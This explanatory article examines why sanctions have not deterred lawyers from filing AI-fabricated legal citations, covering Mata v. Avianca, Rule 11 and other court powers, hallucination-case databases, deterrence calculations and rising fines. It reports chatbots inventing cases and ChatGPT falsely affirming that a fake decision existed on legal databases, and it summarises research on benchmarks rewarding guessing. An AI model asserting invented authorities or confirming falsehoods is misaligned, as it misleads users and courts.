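# Why court sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing AI-fabricated citations

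## Fabricated citations and the powers courts have to punish them

Since 2023, lawyers in the United States and other countries have filed court papers that cite decisions no court ever issued. Typically the lawyer had used a generative AI tool, often a chatbot such as ChatGPT, to research or write the paper, and the tool had made up the decisions. Judges have responded with sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct in a case, including fines, reprimands and orders to pay the other side's fees, but the filings have continued. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 of them, some by lawyers and some by pro se litigants, who represent themselves in court. Explanations of why sanctions have not stopped the filings differ, and most depend on how the false citations arise and what a judge may do about them.

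### What a citation is for

Courts in common-law countries decide cases partly by following earlier decisions. To persuade a judge, a lawyer cites cases in which other judges ruled the way the lawyer wants. In the citation "Miccosukee Tribe v. United States, 516 F.3d 1235 (11th Cir. 2008)", the names are the parties, "516 F.3d 1235" means volume 516, page 1235 of the Federal Reporter's third series, and the parentheses contain the court and the year. A second page number, called a pincite, often follows the first and marks the exact passage.

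Judges do some research of their own, but the American system leaves most of the work to the two sides. Courts "rely on the parties to frame the issues for decision", as Bush (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, quoting the Supreme Court. If neither the opponent nor the judge catches a false citation, the court may decide the case on law that does not exist.

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real filings into five kinds.

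| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A pro se plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. |
| Mismatched case name | A lawyer cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with a database number that belongs to another case, Dolberry v. Jakob. |
| Wrong page | A brief points to page 511 of a decision for material on page 514. |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff attributed to the Supreme Court's Chambers v. NASCO a quotation that does not appear in it. |
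| Misrepresented holding | A lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin, a real Pennsylvania decision, for a rule on proving defamation that it does not contain. |

A fabricated citation is a reference to a decision, statute or quotation that does not exist. Misrepresented authority is a real decision cited for something it does not say. AI tools produce both, and both are usually called "hallucinations". Catching a misrepresentation requires reading the decision. Confirming that a decision does not exist can also take a long time, since one failed search does not prove it. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases.

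### Why language models invent citations

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements by large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to both stages of their training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they cannot infer arbitrary facts such as birthdays this way. The paper proves that, for such facts, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

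Kalai and colleagues do not discuss case law, but their argument extends easily to it. Citations have a very regular form, which a model reproduces without difficulty. But the volume and page numbers of an obscure case are about as arbitrary as a birthday. The output is then a correctly formatted citation with the wrong content.

Post-training, the second stage, should teach the model to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting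 *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* set at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a paper from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, shows the difference this can make. On one factual test, the company's older o4-mini model answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A newer model declined to answer about half the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong.

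Giving the model a search function reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because the same scoring rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Progress between models has also been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and counted citations that matched no real case or carried the wrong name. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Those models date from late 2023 to late 2025, so current ones may perform differently.

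### Mata v. Avianca

The first such case to attract wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. He sued in a state court in February 2022, and the airline moved the case to the federal trial court in Manhattan. Judge Castel found that Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise there, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers while Schwartz did the work.

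In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. When he first asked it to argue the point, it gave general statements and no cases. He then asked only for decisions that supported his side, with prompts such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced cases. Bush, quoting earlier rulings, observed that hallucinations are more likely when little or no authority supports what the user asks for.

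LoDuca filed the paper under penalty of perjury on March 1. He had checked it for style but had read none of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. Judge Castel also searched and could not find several of them. On April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had come clean at about this point. Instead LoDuca got more time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. On April 25 LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with copies of the supposed decisions attached. The invented ones were only excerpts, and one cited itself as precedent. Another, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, began as a claim over a man's death, then became a different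 man's complaint that the airline had turned him away from an overbooked flight.

Schwartz had looked for Varghese, failed to find it, and said nothing. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and got the response that it existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. He admitted using ChatGPT only on May 25, after Castel had issued a show-cause order, which requires a lawyer to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Even then he said he had used the chatbot to supplement his research, but at a hearing on June 8 he conceded that he had done no other research.

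The lawyers acknowledged that six decisions were invented. Elrod later put the number at seven, and *Harboring No Hallucinations*, by the law professor Alberto Rodriguez (2026), put it at nine. The counts may differ because Avianca's lawyers had listed seven decisions and Castel had demanded copies of nine.

Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had signed the March filing without any inquiry and had sworn to an affidavit he had no basis for. Schwartz had known facts that made it highly probable that two of the cases did not exist, and had avoided confirming it. Carelessness would not have been enough for this finding. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable," Castel wrote. He imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and made the lawyers write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as having written an invented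 opinion. He ordered no training, because the firm had already arranged some, and no payment of Avianca's legal fees, because Avianca had not asked for it.

Castel attached the text of Varghese to his ruling as a warning. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both added the fake opinion to their databases with working links, then removed its text within days.

### The sanctioning powers

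Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil cases in the federal trial courts. Under the rule, anyone who signs, files or later defends a paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. The rule applies to both lawyers and pro se litigants, and a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

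The state of mind that Rule 11 requires depends on who raises the matter. If the opposing party asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, even if the mistake was honest. But the opponent must first give the offender a 21-day "safe harbor" to withdraw or correct the filing and so avoid sanctions. There is no such period when the judge acts alone, so some appeals courts, including the Second Circuit, which covers New York, require proof of bad faith. A lawyer who was merely careless can then go unpunished. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of United States v. Cohen, where the court declined to impose sanctions because nobody had established bad faith.

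Rule 11 also limits the penalty to "what suffices to deter repetition of the conduct" by the offender or by others in a similar position. Castel took this to mean the least severe sanction that would achieve that purpose. Rodriguez recounts that judges rarely used the original 1938 rule, which required bad faith. A 1983 revision replaced that requirement with a reasonableness test and made sanctions mandatory, and critics complained that it discouraged lawyers from making novel arguments. In response, the 1993 version made sanctions optional, added the safe harbor and the limit on severity, and let courts award the opponent's fees only if the opponent had moved for sanctions.

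Courts also have inherent power to punish abuse of their own process, even without a written rule. This power covers parties as well as lawyers and gives the judge a wide choice of penalties, but it requires bad faith or equivalent conduct. In practice, judges have considerable room to infer bad faith. The two lawyers in Whiting filed briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations, then refused to explain them and called the court's show-cause order void. Bush found that the lawyers had an improper purpose because they had tried to force a result that the real law did not support.

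A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, lets a court charge a lawyer personally for the extra costs and fees he causes if he "multiplies the proceedings in any case unreasonably and vexatiously". Courts disagree about what state of mind the lawyer must have. A Fourth Circuit opinion reproduced by Omnilex, a legal research service, requires bad faith, while the Sixth Circuit requires "more than negligence but less than bad faith", in a passage collected on Syfert's *Red Carpet Studios Div. of Source Advantage, Ltd. v. Sater* page. Courts also disagree about whom the statute covers. Margiotta's *Affirming Firm Sanctions* counts five federal appeals courts that apply it to law firms and three that apply it only to individuals. Judge Castel declined to use § 1927 in Mata because the fake cases had not been a delaying tactic. Judge Failla did invoke it over AI-generated citations in a later case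 described by National Law Review.

Appeals courts have different rules from trial courts. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 46(c) lets them discipline lawyers who practise before them for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" or for breaking a court rule. Its text does not mention bad faith. Elrod's court applied it to a lawyer whose brief contained 16 fabricated quotations. The court treated her failure to check the brief as unbecoming conduct in itself, and increased the penalty because of her evasive answers afterwards. Bush's court used Rule 38, on frivolous appeals, which does not require intent but allows only costs and fees. It needed its inherent power to impose any further penalty.

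The bodies that license lawyers have separate powers to suspend or disbar them, and a judge can ask them to act by making a bar referral. Most of the relevant duties do not depend on intent. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, Restrepo and colleagues treat an unnoticed fake citation as a failure of competence and diligence. It becomes a breach of the duty of candor, which forbids *knowingly* false statements to a court, if the lawyer learns of the falsehood or has strong notice of it and continues to rely on the citation. Partners who fail to supervise junior lawyers can also be held responsible for those lawyers' filings. Neither bar discipline nor Rule 46(c) applies to pro se litigants, because they have no law licence.

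### Deterrence

A penalty can deter the person who receives it (specific deterrence) or others who hear of it (general deterrence). Castel imposed the $5,000 penalty for both purposes. But he thought Schwartz and LoDuca were unlikely to reoffend because they had clean records, their remorse seemed sincere, and the publicity had been humiliating. The penalty's main purpose was therefore to deter other lawyers.

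How well a penalty deters misconduct depends on its severity and its certainty, which is the chance that an offender will be caught and punished. The simplest model multiplies the two. A lawyer with a one in a hundred chance of a $5,000 fine faces an average loss of $50, and doubling either the fine or the chance of punishment raises that to $100. The model assumes that the lawyer knows the citations may be false and weighs the risk of filing them anyway. Schwartz testified that when Avianca's lawyers first challenged the cases he had cited, it had not occurred to him that they might be invented. Castel rejected his further claim that he still could not imagine this in the weeks before the show-cause order of May 4.

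## What the case counts show about deterrence

NPR's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (April 3, 2026) reported, based on case counts, that sanctions did not seem to have deterred lawyers much. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris who keeps a public list of court decisions about AI errors, told NPR that ten cases had recently come from ten different courts on a single day. His list had passed 1,200 cases, about 800 of them from US courts, and he said the rate was still increasing.

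Two weeks earlier, the law professor Eugene Volokh had named six US courts that remarked on false citations or quotations on Friday, March 20, in *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions Noting Fake Cites* (2026), a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Four were state appeals courts and two were federal trial courts. Lawyers had written four of the filings, and self-represented litigants the other two. Charlotin's list soon showed 17 US decisions for March 31 alone, as Volokh reported in *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026). A year before, Volokh had searched Westlaw and found 11 such opinions in a month, which he reported in *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025).

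Single days are poor evidence because people report the busy ones. Charlotin's list now averages about six decisions per working day in 2026, so a day with ten is busy but not extraordinary. Rulings also tend to bunch just before March 31. The Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 requires federal judges to report twice a year which motions they have left undecided for more than six months, and March 31 is one of the two cut-off dates. The totals are more useful, but they depend on what Charlotin includes.

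### What the database records

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions by courts and tribunals, not filings. A decision qualifies if it discusses the use of AI in more than a passing way and the court found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not normally enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, which he calls a judgment call. In one of the earliest entries, from April 2023, two months before *Mata*, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer who had filed a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT.

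Many entries in Charlotin's list involve no sanction, although NPR described it as a tally of courts sanctioning people. Of the 50 entries he dates between November 4 and 17, 2025, he records no outcome for 21 and only a warning for another 11. In one Tennessee case, the court noted the opponent's allegation of non-existent citations but dismissed the suit on other grounds. Of the same 50 entries, 29 concern pro se litigants and 19 concern lawyers. The other two concern a Colombian judge, whose order the country's supreme court quashed, and an expert witness in Germany, who lost the whole fee.

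Jukka Ruohonen, a software and security researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, analysed the list when it had 719 entries. In *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026), he found that about 28% had ended in warnings and about 19% in fines. He also cautioned that Charlotin has not openly documented how he collects the cases. Coding the entries also involves some judgment. The entry for *Mata* records ten fabricated decisions, while the lawyers acknowledged six.

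The database also misses many cases. Volokh gives three reasons: many false citations go unnoticed, judges who notice one often don't mention it in a decision, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom reach any searchable database. Charlotin's entries support the third reason. Of the 50 from mid-November 2025, 34 are American, and at least 28 of those come from federal courts, yet state and local courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). The American part of the database therefore appears to cover mostly federal courts.

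### The totals since 2025

The list had 87 cases on May 18, 2025, when Volokh wrote about it in *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025). By December 29 it had 712. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that about 90% of them were written in 2025. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of how well AI models recognise missing legal authority, gives the latest total as 2,203.

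| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 18, 2025 | 87 | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 19, 2026 | 2,203 | 4.8 |

Charlotin told Bloomberg that he was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. Since then the pace has stayed at about five a day. The total is still growing quickly, but these figures suggest that it stopped accelerating around the turn of the year, which is hard to reconcile with his remark to NPR in April. The pace may have levelled off because of limits on his collecting rather than a change in the courts, since he started the list himself, alongside his teaching, and told Bloomberg that keeping it up was "starting to feel a bit too much".

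Charlotin can also add a case long after the court decides it. Demir reports that 1,264 of the 2,203 decisions date from 2026, or about 4.3 for each day of the year so far. That leaves 939 from earlier years, but the list had only 712 entries at the end of December, so Charlotin must have added more than 220 older decisions since then. The figure for 2026 will probably grow in the same way, so comparing this year with last year is likely to understate the increase.

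The pace of cases also rose in a separate count that covers only federal courts. The University of Illinois Chicago Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports 367 cases in all of 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, over twice the average pace of 2025.

Britain's numbers are smaller but have also risen. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three UK cases in February 2025. His count reached 76 by early September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by October 28 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He had expected better technology to have solved the problem by then. Lee's list, like Charlotin's, includes suspected and disputed cases. He provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these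 shares do not show which group makes more errors.

### American lawyers by year

Most of the sanctions in dispute are aimed at lawyers, so a total made up mostly of pro se litigants is weak evidence of whether lawyers have changed their habits. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's file on October 12, 2026 and separated the two groups. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 concerned pro se litigants and 587 involved a lawyer. Entries involving lawyers numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. If that pace continues, 2026 will end with about 460, or 2.2 times the 2025 figure.

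Vaquill's count has some outside support from Elrod's February 2026 opinion in *Fletcher*, which gave the database's number of US cases involving lawyers as 239. Vaquill's figures add up to 225 by the end of 2025, which is reasonably close, allowing for new cases in January and February and older ones that Charlotin added later. But the lawyers' series has the same weaknesses as the rest of the list. Only 116 of the 587 entries are flagged for a professional sanction, and in 321 the use of AI is only implied.

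### The missing denominator

A rising number of decisions does not by itself prove that sanctions have failed. The yearly count depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, what share of those filings contain a false citation, and how often courts catch the false citations and write about them. Sanctions are supposed to lower the share of filings with a false citation, which nobody has measured.

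The number of filings with false citations can rise even when sanctions deter lawyers. Suppose lawyers prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year and 2% of them, or 200, contain a false citation. The next year they prepare 50,000, but sanctions have made them more careful, so only 1%, or 500, contain one. The number of bad filings is two and a half times what it was, although the error rate has halved. At the old rate there would have been 1,000, but a list of court decisions cannot include the 500 bad filings that the sanctions prevented.

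Better detection would widen the gap further. If courts caught one bad filing in ten in the first year and one in five in the second, the number of decisions would rise from 20 to 100. All these figures are invented, but each change they illustrate has probably happened to some degree.

Opponents now have more reason to look for fake citations, since Bloomberg reports that they have learned to ask for payment for the time they spend contesting an AI-tainted motion. Courts have also begun to fault lawyers who miss the other side's fake citations. According to the ABA Journal, the federal appeals court in Chicago and a federal trial court in Mississippi have done so, and a California appeals court imposed penalties after neither the opposing lawyer nor the trial judge had caught the hallucinations. But the errors may be getting harder to catch. Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters involved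 misrepresented authority, which can be detected only by reading the decision. No source measures what share of false citations courts catch, so it is hard to tell how far these changes offset each other.

Courts also issue decisions months after the filings they concern. In *Mata*, Castel ruled nearly four months after the false filing. If lawyers started checking citations after hearing NPR's report in April 2026, the count would hardly have changed before the summer. The delay could therefore hide a recent improvement, but it cannot explain three years of growth since *Mata*.

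Law professor Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, according to *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) in the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina. This would give a much better count of sanctions, including some that never reach Charlotin's database, but it would not show how many filings lawyers prepared correctly with AI.

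### How fast AI use has grown

Surveys show that lawyers' use of AI has risen steeply. 8am (2026), which makes software for law firms, found that the share of legal professionals using general-purpose AI tools at work rose from 31% to 69% in a year. It surveyed about 1,300 people between September 19 and October 18, 2025, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), based on 506 lawyers, found that the share of law-firm lawyers who use AI at least three times a week had risen from 27% to 47%, and that more of them were using it to prepare court filings. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 83% of more than 700 lawyers surveyed used AI at work. AI use is nearly as common in small practices. The software company Clio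 found it among 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms, in figures collected in the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026).

Some of these surveys come from companies that sell AI tools to lawyers, and all count users rather than filings. A lawyer who uses a chatbot only for emails adds nothing to the risk of a fake citation. To study filings directly, Shah and Levy drew 200 federal civil complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a text came from an AI model. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. It flagged 1.0% in 2023, and the share rose every year, reaching 18.0% in early 2026. The complaints came from an archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most of the documents, so the sample overrepresents cases with lawyers.

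Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind Pangram did not include legal text, and that such detectors both flag human writing and miss reworded AI text. Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the concern about false alarms. If it missed AI text, the true share would be higher than 18%. The small sample is a bigger limitation, since the increase from 2025 to 2026 was from 21 flagged complaints to 36.

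Courts are also receiving more filings. Shah and Levy found that cases with lawyers averaged 18.2 docket entries in their first 180 days before capable AI models arrived, and 22.5 by mid-2025. The increase is larger among people without lawyers, because there are also more of them. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that their share of federal civil plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. The complaints that showed signs of AI drafting contained more citations than the others. Georgetown Law attributes at least some of the growth in self-representation to household debt and weaker federal enforcement rather than to AI. Whatever the cause, courts receive more filings from people who are poorly equipped to check a citation, and the database's total rises with them.

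### Comparing the two kinds of growth

The lawyers' entries that Vaquill counted can be set beside the share of complaints that Shah and Levy found to contain AI text.

| Year | US entries involving lawyers | Complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 14 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 207 | 10.5% |
| 2026 | 361 (to October 12) | 18.0% (early in the year) |

From 2024 to 2025, lawyers' entries in Charlotin's database rose nearly fifteenfold, while the share of complaints with AI text tripled, so wider use of AI cannot by itself explain the increase. If the error rate stayed the same, a false citation must have become about five times as likely to be recorded. That likelihood probably did rise somewhat, since the database was drawing press coverage by May 2025 and several entries credit outsiders who sent Charlotin cases. But a fivefold change seems too large to attribute to closer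 attention alone, and lawyers may also have begun using AI for riskier work.

In 2026, by contrast, the lawyers' entries are on pace to reach 2.2 times the 2025 total, and the share of complaints with AI text is 1.7 times as high. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.3. If courts and Charlotin became a third more likely to catch and record a false citation, the error rate did not change. For sanctions to have halved the error rate, detection would have had to become about 2.6 times as likely in a single year.

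This calculation is rough because complaints mostly set out facts, while false citations tend to appear in later briefs, where AI use may have grown faster. The figures best fit an error rate that has changed little since 2025. A moderate deterrent effect is also possible, but a large one would fit the figures only if detection had improved dramatically.

Even a measured fall in the error rate would not show whether sanctions deter lawyers, because the AI tools also change. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that error rates differ between models, and that newer models put more citations into each document and draw them from less familiar cases. A lawyer who checks citations as carefully as before could therefore file more false ones one year and fewer the next, depending on the model.

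### Whether a lower rate would be enough

Someone can accept all of this and still think that sanctions have failed. Courts began fining lawyers to stop fake citations, not just to slow their growth, and Liu and colleagues point out that hallucinated citations were exceedingly rare before generative AI. A lawyer who opens every cited case will notice when one does not exist, whatever tool produced it, so it is not unreasonable to expect a number close to zero. Judges have also said that the penalties are not working. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana, quoted by Liu and colleagues, wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", and a year later the Fifth Circuit said in *Fletcher* that the problem was getting worse.

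These statements are weaker evidence about the error rate than they appear, because judges see the bad filings but know no more than anyone else about how many good ones lawyers prepared with AI. *Fletcher* relied partly on Charlotin's count, so it does not confirm that count independently.

Judges know how much work each false citation makes for them, and the total depends on the number of bad filings rather than the rate. Bloomberg describes a New York case in which Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst found that five of the decisions cited in a motion on a routine point of civil procedure did not exist. Before he could deal with the motion, Dunst had to research the law on lawyers' misuse of AI and write an order imposing sanctions. If the number of such filings goes from 200 to 500, judges have to do that work 300 more times, even if lawyers as a group have become twice as careful.

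## How courts have raised the penalties since 2023

Castel set the penalty in *Mata* at $5,000, mainly to warn other lawyers. Since then, judges have ordered some lawyers to pay more than $50,000, and have removed others from their cases, suspended them, or dismissed their clients' claims. Most of the harshest orders date from mid-2025 or later. But the typical fine is still $5,000 or less.

### Flat fines

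Many judges still impose a single sum, as Castel did. In July 2025 a federal court in Colorado fined two lawyers defending Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, against a defamation suit. Their response to a motion about trial evidence contained nearly thirty defective citations, some to cases that do not exist. According to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a summary of 19 American cases, counsel admitted using AI only when the judge asked, and the record undercut their explanation that they had filed the wrong version. The lead lawyer and his firm had to pay $3,000 between them, and his co-counsel another $3,000.

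In May 2026 the court fined the lead lawyer and his firm a further $5,000 because a post-trial brief had presented a trial court's decision as one by the federal appeals court. The judge doubted that this was only human error, and said a seasoned lawyer should not make such a mistake with or without AI. The lawyer said he had stepped back from trial work for health reasons, so the judge did not refer him to the bar.

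Fines of a few thousand dollars or less are common. The Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500. In a case described in The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge wrote that ignorance of the risks of AI was "no longer an excuse". The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, then granted part of his motion.

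Flat fines have also gone much higher. In March 2026 Bush's court fined the two lawyers in *Whiting* $15,000 each, saying that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". It also made them pay double costs and their opponents' legal fees on appeal, which UIC Law Library puts at more than $30,000. But both lawyers had also defied the show-cause order, and both had disciplinary records. One had received a public censure in 2017 for lack of candor, and a federal trial court had suspended the other for five years in August 2025 for lying to it. A lawyer with as many fake citations and a clean record might have paid much less.

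### A price for each error

In December 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals began to base fines on the number of errors, at $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The first case was *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), in which a lawyer had filed a brief that Chief Judge Lagesen described as "littered with fabricated cases". ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports that the fine came to $2,000, for two citations and one quotation.

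The next brief was much worse, with at least 15 invented citations and at least nine invented quotations. It was the opening brief that William Ghiorso, a lawyer in Salem, filed in an appeal involving the state's liquor and cannabis regulator. The opposing lawyers pointed out the problem in April 2025, but Ghiorso did not address it in his reply brief. He did so only when the judges questioned him in November, telling them that his office had used AI for an outline and that his staff had then copied material from search results.

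At the court's rates, Ghiorso's 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations would have brought a fine of $16,500. In March 2026 the court fined him $10,000 instead, citing his detailed explanation, his office's new procedures and his having responded to the court before it published those rates. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports that the presiding judge also noted his serious health problems. The court let him file a redacted brief, with a certification, so his client did not lose the appeal.

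Under a schedule like Oregon's, the fine rises with the number of errors, and a lawyer can calculate it in advance. The schedule sets the same fine for a citation that might decide the case as for one that supports a side point. In Ghiorso's case, the judges still used their discretion and reduced the total by almost 40%. The predictability of the fines may also be a weakness, as a federal judge in Oregon said when he adopted the same amounts.

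### Fee awards

That judge was Mark Clarke, a magistrate judge in Oregon's federal trial court, and the case was *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Joanne Couvrette had sued two of her brothers in 2021 over control of the family's winery and sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Stephen Brigandi, a San Diego lawyer whose son was dating Couvrette's daughter, represented the plaintiffs for free. He had no Oregon licence, so he needed a local lawyer on the case, and Timothy Murphy took that role.

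Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) uses Clarke's orders to set out the sequence of filings. In January 2025 the plaintiffs asked Clarke to decide the case without a trial, in a motion that cited two nonexistent cases. Their next brief, on April 4, cited seven more. On the same day, the brothers' lawyers identified the first two and suggested that AI had invented them. The plaintiffs' reply on May 2 nevertheless cited another six and attributed invented quotations to eight real sources.

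Later that month, after the brothers had asked for sanctions, the plaintiffs filed amended briefs. They had removed the fake cases and quotations but kept the legal claims that depended on them, now without citations. In one place, they had only removed the quotation marks around an invented passage. Clarke called this an attempted coverup. He also found no sign that Brigandi had checked the amended briefs, and wrote that the case was "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume".

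In December 2025 Clarke struck the briefs and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. Unrebutted evidence suggested that Couvrette, who had often represented herself in other lawsuits, had probably used AI to draft the briefs. Rule 11 does not allow a judge to fine a represented client for unsupported legal arguments, but Clarke considered her share of the responsibility when he dismissed the claims.

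Clarke based Brigandi's fine on the amounts the Oregon Court of Appeals had used, but he thought they were not enough by themselves. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer who knows the fine for a fake case may decide that the time saved is worth it. He therefore also ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay the legal fees their violations had caused the brothers, and in March 2026 he set the total and how it would be divided.

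| | Brigandi | Murphy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine (15 cases at $500, 8 quotations at $1,000) | $15,500.00 | none |
| Share of the brothers' legal fees | $80,498.72 | $14,205.66 |
| Total | $95,998.72 | $14,205.66 |

The figure of about $110,000 is therefore the combined total for two lawyers, exactly $110,204.38. ComplexDiscovery gives $109,700 and attributes it in one place to a single attorney and in another to several Oregon cases together, but neither description fits the orders. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) gives the same fine, fee total and 15% share for Murphy as Vaquill AI.

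Murphy had not written or signed any of the briefs. He looked over the first one three days after Brigandi filed it and did not review the later ones. Clarke accepted that a local lawyer does not ordinarily have to check the lead lawyer's citations. But the court's rules require local lawyers to "meaningfully participate", and Clarke found that Murphy had deliberately chosen not to supervise at all. In autumn 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported a Delaware federal case in which the judge sanctioned two lawyers but not their local colleague, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

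By June 12, 2026, Brigandi had not paid the $15,500, and the court ordered him to explain why it should not hold him in contempt. He replied in July that he had never used AI, cited his health, and asked the court to withdraw the sanctions. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

Several other fee awards have reached five figures. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, a federal judge in southern Alabama found in March 2026 that a lawyer had acted in bad faith by filing several papers with fabricated citations and false statements of law. UIC Law Library reports that the judge ordered him to pay more than $55,000 for the time his opponents had spent on the fabrications. For the next twelve months he must also file a copy of the ruling in every case he appears in. The judge recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise law.

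In December 2025, a state judge in Chicago ordered a large law firm to pay $49,500 in its opponent's fees and one of its lawyers to pay another $10,000. The firm's brief for the city's housing authority had misrepresented the law 14 times.

The size of a fee award depends on how much the other side spent, so it is a poor measure of how seriously the judge took the misconduct. Fees make up 86% of the Couvrette total. A lawyer who files the same fake cases will owe less if the opponent has cheaper lawyers or notices the fakes sooner.

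Totals of these penalties can also be unreliable. ComplexDiscovery counted at least $145,000 in American sanctions for the first quarter of 2026, including only $250 in February, but the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 fine in *Fletcher* on February 18. UIC Law Library found more than $225,000 in legal fees in four federal cases from the same quarter.

### Reprimand and removal from the case

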